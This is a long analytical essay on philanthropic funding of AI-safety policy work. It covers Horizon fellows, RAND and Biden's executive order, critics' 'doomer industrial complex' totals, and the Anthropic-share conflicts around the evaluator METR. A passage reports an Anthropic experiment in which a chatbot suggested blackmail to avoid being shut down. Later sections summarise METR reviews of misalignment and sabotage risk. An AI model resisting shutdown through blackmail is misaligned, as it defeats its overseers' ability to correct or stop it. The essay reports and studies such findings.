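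No report in the series traced any provision of a bill to a Horizon fellow. The closest later case concerns export controls, which limit the sale of advanced computer chips to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of top-end chips. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. As the Examiner acknowledged, national security hawks also tend to support such controls, so Banks had reasons to introduce the bill with or without a fellow.

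Horizon itself published better evidence of policy work. Its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described her as "supporting export controls", and another fellow studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. This is hard to reconcile with Horizon's claim to have no policy agenda, if that means fellows don't advance policies. But it is compatible with Horizon's narrower claim that the host sets the agenda, because the committee may have asked for this work.

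The reports showed that the fellows had access but did not establish whether that access affected legislation. The lack of evidence for an effect does little to refute the critics, because congressional drafting is mostly private and offices refused to answer the relevant questions. A fellow could have changed a bill without any reporter finding out.

### RAND and President Biden's order

The evidence of influence was much stronger for RAND. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of Matheny, by then its president, who put the money into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10 million in May for biosecurity research, Politico reported, and $10.5 million in October (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*).

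In April 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it, described it as "not a RAND report", and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said the document was not yet final.

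On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Section 4 of which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their work to the government. On 15 December Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order. Cruz gave details in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, also from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to the letter, Politico found that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, while a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from a senior RAND official's congressional testimony in September 2023.

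The written drafts and matching list of recommendations support the claim that RAND influenced the order, and the reports on fellows lacked evidence of this kind. It is harder to say whether Open Philanthropy influenced RAND. RAND told Politico that the money had no bearing on its recommendations, and Open Philanthropy said it made its first gift because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it. The donor probably chose someone whose views it already liked and gave him the means to do more. The October gift came in the month the order was signed, too late to have paid for much of the drafting.

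That is a fairly good example of private money helping a set of views reach the president, though it would be a poor example of a donor buying a conclusion. Readers who think billionaires should not be able to promote views in this way have a reasonable objection, even if the order was wise.

Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. This is wrong, because Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of its money, and it had given a grant to OpenAI, not received one. Cruz also accused RAND of helping the administration to censor social media, citing its research on misinformation. Raji had feared that Open Philanthropy's network would draw attention away from misinformation, but Cruz attacked part of that network for working on it. Critics used the same grants to support opposite complaints about policy, which suggests that the source of the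 money is a poor guide to the recipients' aims.

In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which was setting up an AI Safety Institute. They were concerned about the research the new institute might fund, and complained that organisations in the field "produce nonreproducible research, hide behind secrecy" and make claims without evidence. The letter did not name RAND, but DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* took RAND to be the target because the letter refers to one of its reports.

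The letter differs from the rest of the series because most of its complaint was about methods. Anyone could answer that complaint by publishing data and submitting work to review, and the answer would be equally good whoever had paid for the research. The committee had a Horizon fellow two months before the letter, so if Horizon's purpose was to protect the field from criticism, it failed in this case.

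### Fellows whom technology companies helped to pay

Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other groups had long paid for technical fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists there since 1973, and TechCongress, a newer programme, does the same for technologists. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in its sixteenth group, who are working in House and Senate offices in 2026 and advising on subjects including AI, privacy and export controls.

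On 3 December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies were helping to fund AAAS's AI fellows in Congress. Five companies provided about 35% of the fellows' funding, according to Asia Business Daily's summary of the report, *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which named Microsoft and Google. Stretton's description of an industry placing staffers in Congress fits this arrangement better than it fits Horizon, because these companies sell AI products and would have to obey the rules Congress wrote.

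The precedents show that Horizon followed an existing custom, but not that the custom is sound. Stretton's principle that fellows should stay away from issues in which their funder has an interest would also require AAAS's AI fellows to stop working on AI. A critic who applies the principle only to Horizon needs a further reason for doing so.

One possible reason is that a single donor with definite views can exert more influence in one direction than a mixed group of companies and foundations. That difference is real, but the companies have a more direct financial stake. An office worried about either kind of sponsor could take fellows from more than one programme, or keep a fellow off the bills that matter most to the sponsor.

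In 2022 Politico revealed a precedent in the executive branch, where Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House science office. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) noted that Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook", so at least one of Horizon's critics applied the standard to other donors too.

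Cruz took up both cases in July 2024, in letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Commerce and Transportation (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*). Because the agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people into AI roles, Cruz guessed that borrowed staff had done much of the work. His letters asked for the names, duties and written agreements that would have settled the question, which was a legitimate use of oversight. But Cruz also wrote that "large AI technology companies" were in effect shaping policy from the inside, although the two donors were a former Google executive and a Facebook co-founder spending their own fortunes.

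According to the letter to the National Science Foundation, that agency alone had asked Congress to help fund 1,630 positions under the 1970 Act. Horizon's fellows were a tiny part of a very common practice, although a few advisers on a new and important law can matter more than hundreds of scientists who review grants.

### Horizon since 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service kept growing despite the controversy. It said in a job advertisement that by early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing another 35, its largest group so far. In July it was recruiting for placements in 2027.

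Some of Horizon's money has become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $7.5 million for 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which keep the donors' names out of the filings. The $7.5 million may have come through Coefficient Giving, one of the trust's many users. Horizon could end the uncertainty by publishing the names of its largest donors and the share of its funding each provides, which would also answer the question Zwetsloot left open in 2023.

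Horizon also supports people before they have a government job. Its Career Accelerator offers mentoring, training and up to $100,000 per participant for career development, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). The Senate's disclosure rule applies to staff while an outsider is paying them. It would probably not cover participants who later join a senator's office on an ordinary salary, or fellows whom an office later hires. The donor no longer pays either group, and any influence it still has comes from having helped choose who got the opportunity.

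Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* recommends that Congress hire its own experts so that it relies less on fellows and industry briefings. Zwetsloot made the same argument in 2023 and hoped that programmes like Horizon's would eventually become unnecessary. Progress has been slow. In October 2026 Representative Nate Moran, a Republican active on AI safety, was recruiting a fellow for his personal staff to work only on AI, apparently the first such hire by any House member.

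## How grant records became the "doomer industrial complex"

Politico's reporting covered about a dozen fellows in Washington. In December 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the much broader argument that a few donors had built the whole movement warning of human extinction from AI. By late 2025 David Sacks was using her figures to explain why Americans distrusted AI.

Critics start with public grant data. They add up the grants, trace links between the recipients, attribute a common motive to them, and conclude that public concern about AI is manufactured. The totals and links rest on real records, but the claims about motive and manufactured concern need evidence that grant records cannot supply. The Reece committee used a similar method against American foundations in the 1950s.

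### What the totals count

Weiss-Blatt's first total, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, was half a billion dollars. It covered what EA organisations had spent since 2014 on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), and averages roughly $50 million a year. She took the figures from the funders' websites and public databases of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. She left out spending on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, so the total did measure the kind of work she was criticising.

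Some of her other figures are less reliable. Weiss-Blatt wrote that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds, whereas Inside the Black Box put the share at nearly half. The two figures may cover different periods. She also wrote that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds, which omits Buterin's much larger gift.

The psychologist Steven Pinker used the half-billion figure to argue instead that the same money could have saved 100,000 people from malaria. That works out at $5,000 a life. His objection rests on the judgement that the risk from AI is too small, or too hard to reduce, to justify the spending, and doesn't depend on there being a hidden campaign.

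Weiss-Blatt then doubled her total in a post on X, which was saved to the bookmark page *Test Information Space* by March 2025. She pointed out that two existing summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which she shortened to "over $1 Billion".

The $665 million is probably the value of Buterin's gift. If so, the new total adds money that one charity received to money that other funders paid out. The Institute could spend the gift over many years, and some of it might never go to AI. Weiss-Blatt's own October 2026 map attributes only $486 million to the Institute's whole network. "Over $1 billion" was therefore a reasonable estimate of the money available to the field, but it overstated what the field had spent by then.

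The largest totals come from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in spring 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It described a network of EA donors and people connected with Anthropic that had "deployed" $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion. About half of the $5.9 billion, and probably more, is unrelated to AI.

The group counts $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving. A comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published that March, suggests that this is roughly everything the grantmaker had ever given away. Much of it went to causes such as global health and animal welfare. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts AI safety at about 12% of the grantmaker's giving up to 2024. AI grants have grown quickly since, but even Weiss-Blatt's higher figures imply a total of only about $1 billion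 by the end of 2025, a quarter of the $3.9 billion. AI's share would be smaller if the all-time total were about $7 billion, as Stan reported.

The $37.8 billion is an estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders may one day give. Each has pledged 80% of their wealth. Transformer took a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company, applied it to Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion, and calculated that each pledge was worth roughly $5.4 billion. Seven pledges of that size total $37.8 billion. Without rounding, the total is $38.3 billion, so Bull Moose most likely took the figure from Transformer's article or copied its rounding from somewhere else.

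The pledges depend on the share price, and nobody can make the founders keep them. The pledges also don't commit the money to AI safety. Transformer expected some of it to go to political campaigns and perhaps much of it to health charities that hand out bed nets and malaria medicine.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | December 2023 | EA funders' spending on existential risk from AI since 2014 |
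| Over $1 billion | By March 2025 | Earlier totals plus $665 million for the Future of Life Institute |
| $5.9 billion | Spring 2026 | Coefficient Giving's grants for all causes, plus other donors' giving |
| $37.8 billion | Spring 2026 | Estimated value of the Anthropic founders' pledges, for any cause |

The descriptions also became stronger as the numbers spread. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti wrote that the groups had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", and that Anthropic's founders had pledged another $40 billion to "manipulate American public opinion". The report's summary puts political giving at $611 million, about a tenth of the $6 billion. The summary also applies the 99.8% share going to Democrats to the whole network, while Buzzetti applied it only to Anthropic's founders, board and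 employees.

The New York Post then presented the $5.9 billion as a fortune that "doomers" had been spending. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's article deceptive and noted that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which President Trump gave $1 million. Those ties are a reason to check the group's arithmetic, but they don't make it wrong. The same standard should apply to AI safety groups.

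Bull Moose counted $135 million in political donations from Moskovitz, all to Democrats, and this finding does bear on the complaint about political influence. A Republican official could reasonably keep it in mind when a Moskovitz-funded group offers nonpartisan advice, although a donor's party does not show what a grantee will recommend.

### Sacks's phrase

Earlier in 2025, while Congress was debating a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, Sacks wrote about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" and blamed it for alarming forecasts of job losses. By November he was calling it the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex", in which the armed forces and weapons makers shared an interest in more spending.

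In the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for the gap between Chinese and American opinions of AI. Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States.

This goes well beyond Weiss-Blatt's claim that the network of safety groups was "top down" and not grassroots, because a movement can be top-down without having persuaded the public of anything.

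An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the organization funded nonpartisan work. This answers the charge that it opposes technology, but not the complaint that one funder dominates the field. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about EA, replied to Sacks more directly, arguing that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were more fragmented than she and Sacks suggested, that most people's fears about AI were not the ones the billionaires talked about, and that a risk does not become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

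### The argument in steps

Neither Weiss-Blatt nor Sacks sets the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction of Sacks's version has four premises:

1. A few donors with ties to EA pay for most of the groups that warn of catastrophe from AI.
2. Because these groups share donors, they act as one campaign.
3. The people behind the campaign have some motive other than honest worry about AI.
4. The campaign is the main reason Americans distrust AI.

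From these he concludes that the concern is manufactured, which suggests that policymakers can discount it.

The grant records show that the premise about funding is largely true of the nonprofits, but there are exceptions, including one that Weiss-Blatt herself described. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices because its members expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Weiss-Blatt (2026) contrasted this volunteer group with the well-funded organisations around it in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* and earlier posts for Techdirt. Its two central organisers had worked as a jeweller and a delivery driver. The group is tiny, and its members may have picked up their ideas from better-funded writers, but nobody was paying them to hold them.

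### Does shared funding show coordination?

Sharing a donor makes it easier for groups to coordinate, but many groups with the same donor never do. Medical researchers who depend on the same government agency often criticize each other's work. To show coordination, a critic needs evidence of contact and agreement, such as proof that several groups settled on a message in advance or that a funder approved what they published.

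Weiss-Blatt found a piece of evidence that comes close. The Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a group that criticises the technology industry, for policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community". At least one funder therefore paid to make safety groups' messages more alike. The wording also suggests that the Institute thought those messages still differed.

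Weiss-Blatt also traced the slogan that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. The activist Connor Leahy says it in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Senator Bernie Sanders have repeated it. She calls it false because consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and other laws already apply to AI. The repetition could come from coordination, but catchy lines also spread without it, and Sanders had reason to repeat a line about large companies escaping regulation even without a grant.

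Safety groups have begun to pay for messages more openly. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, described an eight-week fellowship for online video makers who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, from automation to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that got 1.8 million views.

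These groups are coordinating publicity, though they don't fully control what the creators believe or say elsewhere. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told the newspaper he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill people. He had also interviewed critics of AI company hype on his own channel.

Other evidence counts against a single campaign. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now campaigns on AI risk, told the Washington Post that many people in AI safety might be too cosy with AI companies. Some groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others test models for the companies that build them. The record fits several clusters of cooperating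 groups better than one campaign. The tightest cluster is probably the Future of Life Institute's media work.

### Would coordination show insincerity?

People who sincerely believe something also coordinate. Cancer charities agree on a shared message because they want people to stop smoking, and this doesn't suggest that they doubt the danger. The premise about motive therefore needs its own evidence, and critics disagree about what the motive is.

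Bull Moose describes a machine for helping Democrats. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the AI industry spreads talk of future dangers to protect itself from regulation. Sacks holds nearly the opposite view, that such talk is used against the industry.

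These explanations could each be true of different people. But they all rely on inferring a motive from who might benefit, and fear of AI might benefit so many groups that this method can support almost any accusation.

Kayser-Bril's historical comparison suggests what better evidence would look like. In December 1953, executives of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. Evidence that donors or safety groups had similarly planned to spread a fear they did not share would support the claim of insincerity. A list of grants cannot support it, because the list would look the same whether or not the donors shared the fear.

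Some advocates do exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, said at the fellowship's closing event that one of his videos had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is good evidence of sensational presentation, though people who believe in a danger have just as much reason to seek a large audience.

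Weiss-Blatt's criticism of how advocates use that experiment is stronger than her argument about money. In *The AI Doc*, Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher who used to work at Anthropic, says the model learned to blackmail "on its own". According to Weiss-Blatt, Anthropic's researchers put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts to get that result. Anyone can check this against the published experiment, and the criticism doesn't depend on who funds Ladish.

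### Did the campaign cause the distrust?

Sacks's poll compares two countries at one moment. China and the United States differ in their press, politics, recent economic growth and much else, so the gap of 44 percentage points cannot show how American donors affected public opinion. A better test would track American opinion from before the grants to after them, or compare places where the groups campaigned with similar places where they did not.

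The public's specific worries are more informative. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its concerns, below job losses and damage to human relationships. If donors who fear extinction had shaped public opinion, it should rank high. The foundation has some interest in this result, which implies that more publicity is needed. But Weiss-Blatt, who has the opposite interest, largely agrees. One of her 2026 headlines, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, was "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings".

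This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's conclusion. If the warnings did not change public opinion, they cannot be the main reason the public distrusts AI.

The timing also fits poorly with Sacks's claim that the movement turned Americans against AI. According to the Washington Post, donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions for about a decade, and the push to recruit video makers is recent. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. In spring 2026, months after Sacks made his claim, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, still saw a "massive awareness gap."

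Donors could still have affected the public indirectly. The 2023 open letters from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety got heavy press coverage, and some of the alarm they raised may have become a general unease that people now express as worry about jobs. Weiss-Blatt's account of that year also includes causes of alarm that no donor paid for, such as a Google engineer who said a chatbot was sentient and a New York Times columnist's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing. Newspapers then competed to write the most frightening story.

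Donor-funded messages may matter more from now on, because they are now closer to what people already worry about. Creators in the fellowship could meet their 60% quota with videos on workplace automation. If distrust over jobs rises among people who watch these videos, critics will have a stronger case than they had in 2025.

### Could the concern still be false?

A concern might be correct even if donors spread it deliberately. Whether AI could kill large numbers of people depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, and a charity's source of income doesn't change either. An official who has to rely on experts should still ask whether people the donors don't fund agree.

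Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later and wrote that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Pirate Wires (2026), an outlet hostile to EA, reported that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their companies down.

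The employees' warning is striking because a slowdown could cost them a great deal of money, but some of them are less independent of the movement than others. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Hinton is a better example of someone with little to gain from the donors.

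Political opponents of the donors have also taken the risk seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked Open Philanthropy's influence in 2024, called the risk "scary as hell" in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The conservatives Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed a declaration on AI that Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also supported. The declaration is weaker evidence because the Future of Life Institute promoted it and not all of its signatories shared the movement's most extreme fears.

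Independent people share the concern, which shows that donors did not have to create it, but these people can also be wrong. The Washington Post reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but Adelstein told Fortune that even AI developers put the chance of extinction at a few per cent. Both can be true, since a researcher may see no imminent danger and still think a later disaster is possible.

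Surveys of AI researchers ought to help, but critics dispute them too. In *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an episode of Howell and Jarvis's podcast (2024), Weiss-Blatt discussed a survey by the research group AI Impacts while criticising how safety organisations use questionable surveys. Researchers who already worry about AI may be more willing to answer such surveys, and the wording of a question can affect a guess about something that has never happened. These are good reasons to be cautious about an exact percentage. A critic who suspects the sponsor can examine the sampling and the questions, or ask another organisation to repeat the survey.

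### Which concerns get heard

In the strongest version of the argument, several worries about AI may be justified at once, but the ones with rich donors get researchers, conferences, fellowships and films. Officials then hear about those worries more often and may take them for the most important ones. The argument does not depend on anyone conspiring, being insincere or raising a false alarm.

A researcher on AI and biosecurity described this effect in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a repost of Politico's reporting. The researcher said constant repetition was leading policymakers to focus on existential risk, and that they had skipped the earlier question, "Is there risk?" The researcher asked for anonymity "to avoid losing funding". This is one person's account, but the request is some evidence that dependence on donors can discourage criticism.

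Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, made a related complaint to the Washington Post. She argued that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarised the field, so that officials either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it while AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Her complaint covers industry money as well as philanthropic money. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors and executives, raised $125 million in 2025, and Trump has received hundreds of millions of dollars from crypto and AI companies and their executives since 2024, according to the newsletter writer Molly White.

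The same donors leave critics on several sides without funding. A researcher who studies bias could read Weiss-Blatt's half-billion total as how much money the other side had. PauseAI US, which wants to stop the companies, says it has been shut out too. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expected that donors from Anthropic would also pass over PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible would do better. If that happens, the loudest funded warnings may come from people who think the danger is real but that the present companies can manage it. Those who think the danger is overblown and those who want to shut the companies down would both have less money to respond.

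Funding does not completely determine which AI risks get attention. *The AI Doc*, which Weiss-Blatt considers far too kind to the doomers, also featured Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, who are known for their work on AI's present harms. Attention to one danger can also make officials more willing to regulate others. Researchers could study whether the grants crowded out other concerns, for instance by comparing the subjects of congressional hearings, newspaper coverage and academic jobs before and after the large grants began.

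## The Anthropic shares behind the grants, and the independence of evaluators and journalists

By 2026 critics were asking about the donors' investments as well as their grants. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, as Politico had mentioned in 2023, and their investment was now worth billions of dollars. If that wealth pays for grants to organisations that assess or report on AI companies, those organisations may have an indirect interest in Anthropic's success.

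### What the stake is worth

The couple moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not tell the New York Times which nonprofit, according to the article reposted as *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz has said the shares are "entirely in our foundation", according to *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* (Wise, 2026) on the news site Protos. He most likely means the Good Ventures Foundation.

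The foundation's latest tax return does not settle the matter because it names hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments into general categories, and Anthropic was still private. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so if the foundation still holds them directly, they should appear by name in the return for the year to June 2027.

Forbes estimated in November 2025 that the stake was worth $500 million. In April 2026 it put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. Multiplying that percentage by the company's valuation at a later date gives an upper limit on the stake's value at that date.

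| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | About $500 million |
| March 2026 | $380 billion | Up to $3.0 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Up to $7.7 billion |
| November 2026 | Share listing | "Billions", according to the New York Times |

The true figure could be well below the limit. At the May valuation, each tenth of a percentage point was worth almost $1 billion.

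### Bass's argument, link by link

Just before Kevin Bass's post of 14 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and suggested METR as one of them. Bass replied with what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, and the post drew nearly five million views in about a day. Bass links the shares to the foundation, the foundation to METR, and METR's funding to its judgement.

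Bass starts by saying that the Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares and that they make up most of its portfolio. The first claim is probably right, given what Moskovitz has said. The second depends on the shares being worth more than $7.7 billion, which is 0.8% of $965 billion, so Bass appears to have treated Forbes's upper limit as the actual holding. The foundation's return lists $10.1 billion in total assets. If that includes the Anthropic shares at about $500 million, the other assets come to $9.6 billion, and a $7.7 billion stake would make up about 45% of the new total. That is less than the majority Bass claimed, but still a remarkable share for a foundation to hold in one company.

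Bass describes the foundation as the overwhelming funder of the safety groups around Anthropic. This is an exaggeration, though Good Ventures is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

The link from the foundation to METR is much weaker. The donors that METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR received its first large funding, about $17 million, in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund ambitious projects (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). In August 2026 METR announced another $71 million in commitments, raised over six months (METR's *Updates*). Protos converted this to an annual rate of $142 million, but donors often commit money for several years, so METR may have much less than that to spend each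 year.

Some of METR's money came indirectly from Coefficient Giving. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, found that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. That would be 14% of the $71 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected RAND to pass the money to METR, but admits having no proof. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds are another possible route.

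These records establish indirect support. METR's funding page gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether METR depends on the money or could easily do without it. METR could settle the question by listing its large donations and their amounts, as Epoch AI does. Epoch AI would have been an easier target for Bass, because it studies AI companies and depends heavily on Coefficient Giving.

Bass also claims that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did. Pew and the British government would not, and Good Ventures would still have billions in other assets. A collapse in Anthropic's shares would more likely shrink the grants than end them.

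The final step in the argument is that METR therefore cannot risk harming Anthropic. If a damning METR report cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the donors' nonprofit would lose up to $770 million, but METR would see only a small and delayed effect, through whatever part of its income comes indirectly from the donors. The people who manage the donors' money have a much larger interest in the share price. They could pressure a grantee, but Bass gives no example of them doing so.

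### Friendships and free access

Gyges makes a better case against METR, and most of it would still hold if Moskovitz sold every share. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

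Holden Karnofsky connects the grantmaker, the company and the evaluator. He is the former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, and now works at Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had four main authors, including Karnofsky. It rated the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as very low but not negligible. Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside the report. METR had thanked Karnofsky for help in its early work, and his former organisation had paid for METR's incubation. Readers of the review had good reason to want to know about these ties, even if they made no difference to what METR wrote.

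METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but this answers only part of the concern, because it gets free access to their models, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars. METR could pay for that access, but it would still need a company's consent to see an unreleased model or internal records, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei's comparison was to a bank supervisor, which has legal powers that METR lacks.

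METR's founder, Beth Barnes, acknowledged in a fundraising post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free model access as an example. She also wrote that METR had to compete with AI companies for staff. Rules about donations can't remove the personal reason that a researcher who may want to work at Anthropic next year has not to offend it.

When that post was written, METR was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now states that it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. That excludes gifts from current Anthropic staff who became rich through the listing, but it does not obviously cover a large shareholder who never worked there, which is the conflict Bass had in mind. METR could extend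 the rule to major investors and the foundations they control, or at least disclose any such money in each review.

### What METR wrote about Anthropic

METR's published reviews are better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. In May 2026, four months before Bass's post, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it accepted that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests.

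The October review was also critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered whether Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions with catastrophic results. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

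In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and probably did not want that finding.

Bass's theory is difficult to test against these reviews because it predicts two kinds of bias. According to the theory, METR has to protect Anthropic but also belongs to a network that profits from alarm about AI, so either a reassuring review or a frightening one would fit. An Anthropic shareholder would probably benefit most from a report describing very powerful models under excellent control. METR did find that Anthropic was improving its models quickly, but it repeatedly criticised the evidence that they were safe.

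The reviews cannot show whether METR would have published a finding of high risk, because in all three it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. An independent evaluator would agree if the evidence pointed that way, but an evaluator with friends at the company might criticise the methods without challenging the conclusion. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a second evaluator with similar access and no such ties. The May review is somewhat stronger evidence of independence than the later ones, because after September METR had a reputation to defend and a reason to appear critical.

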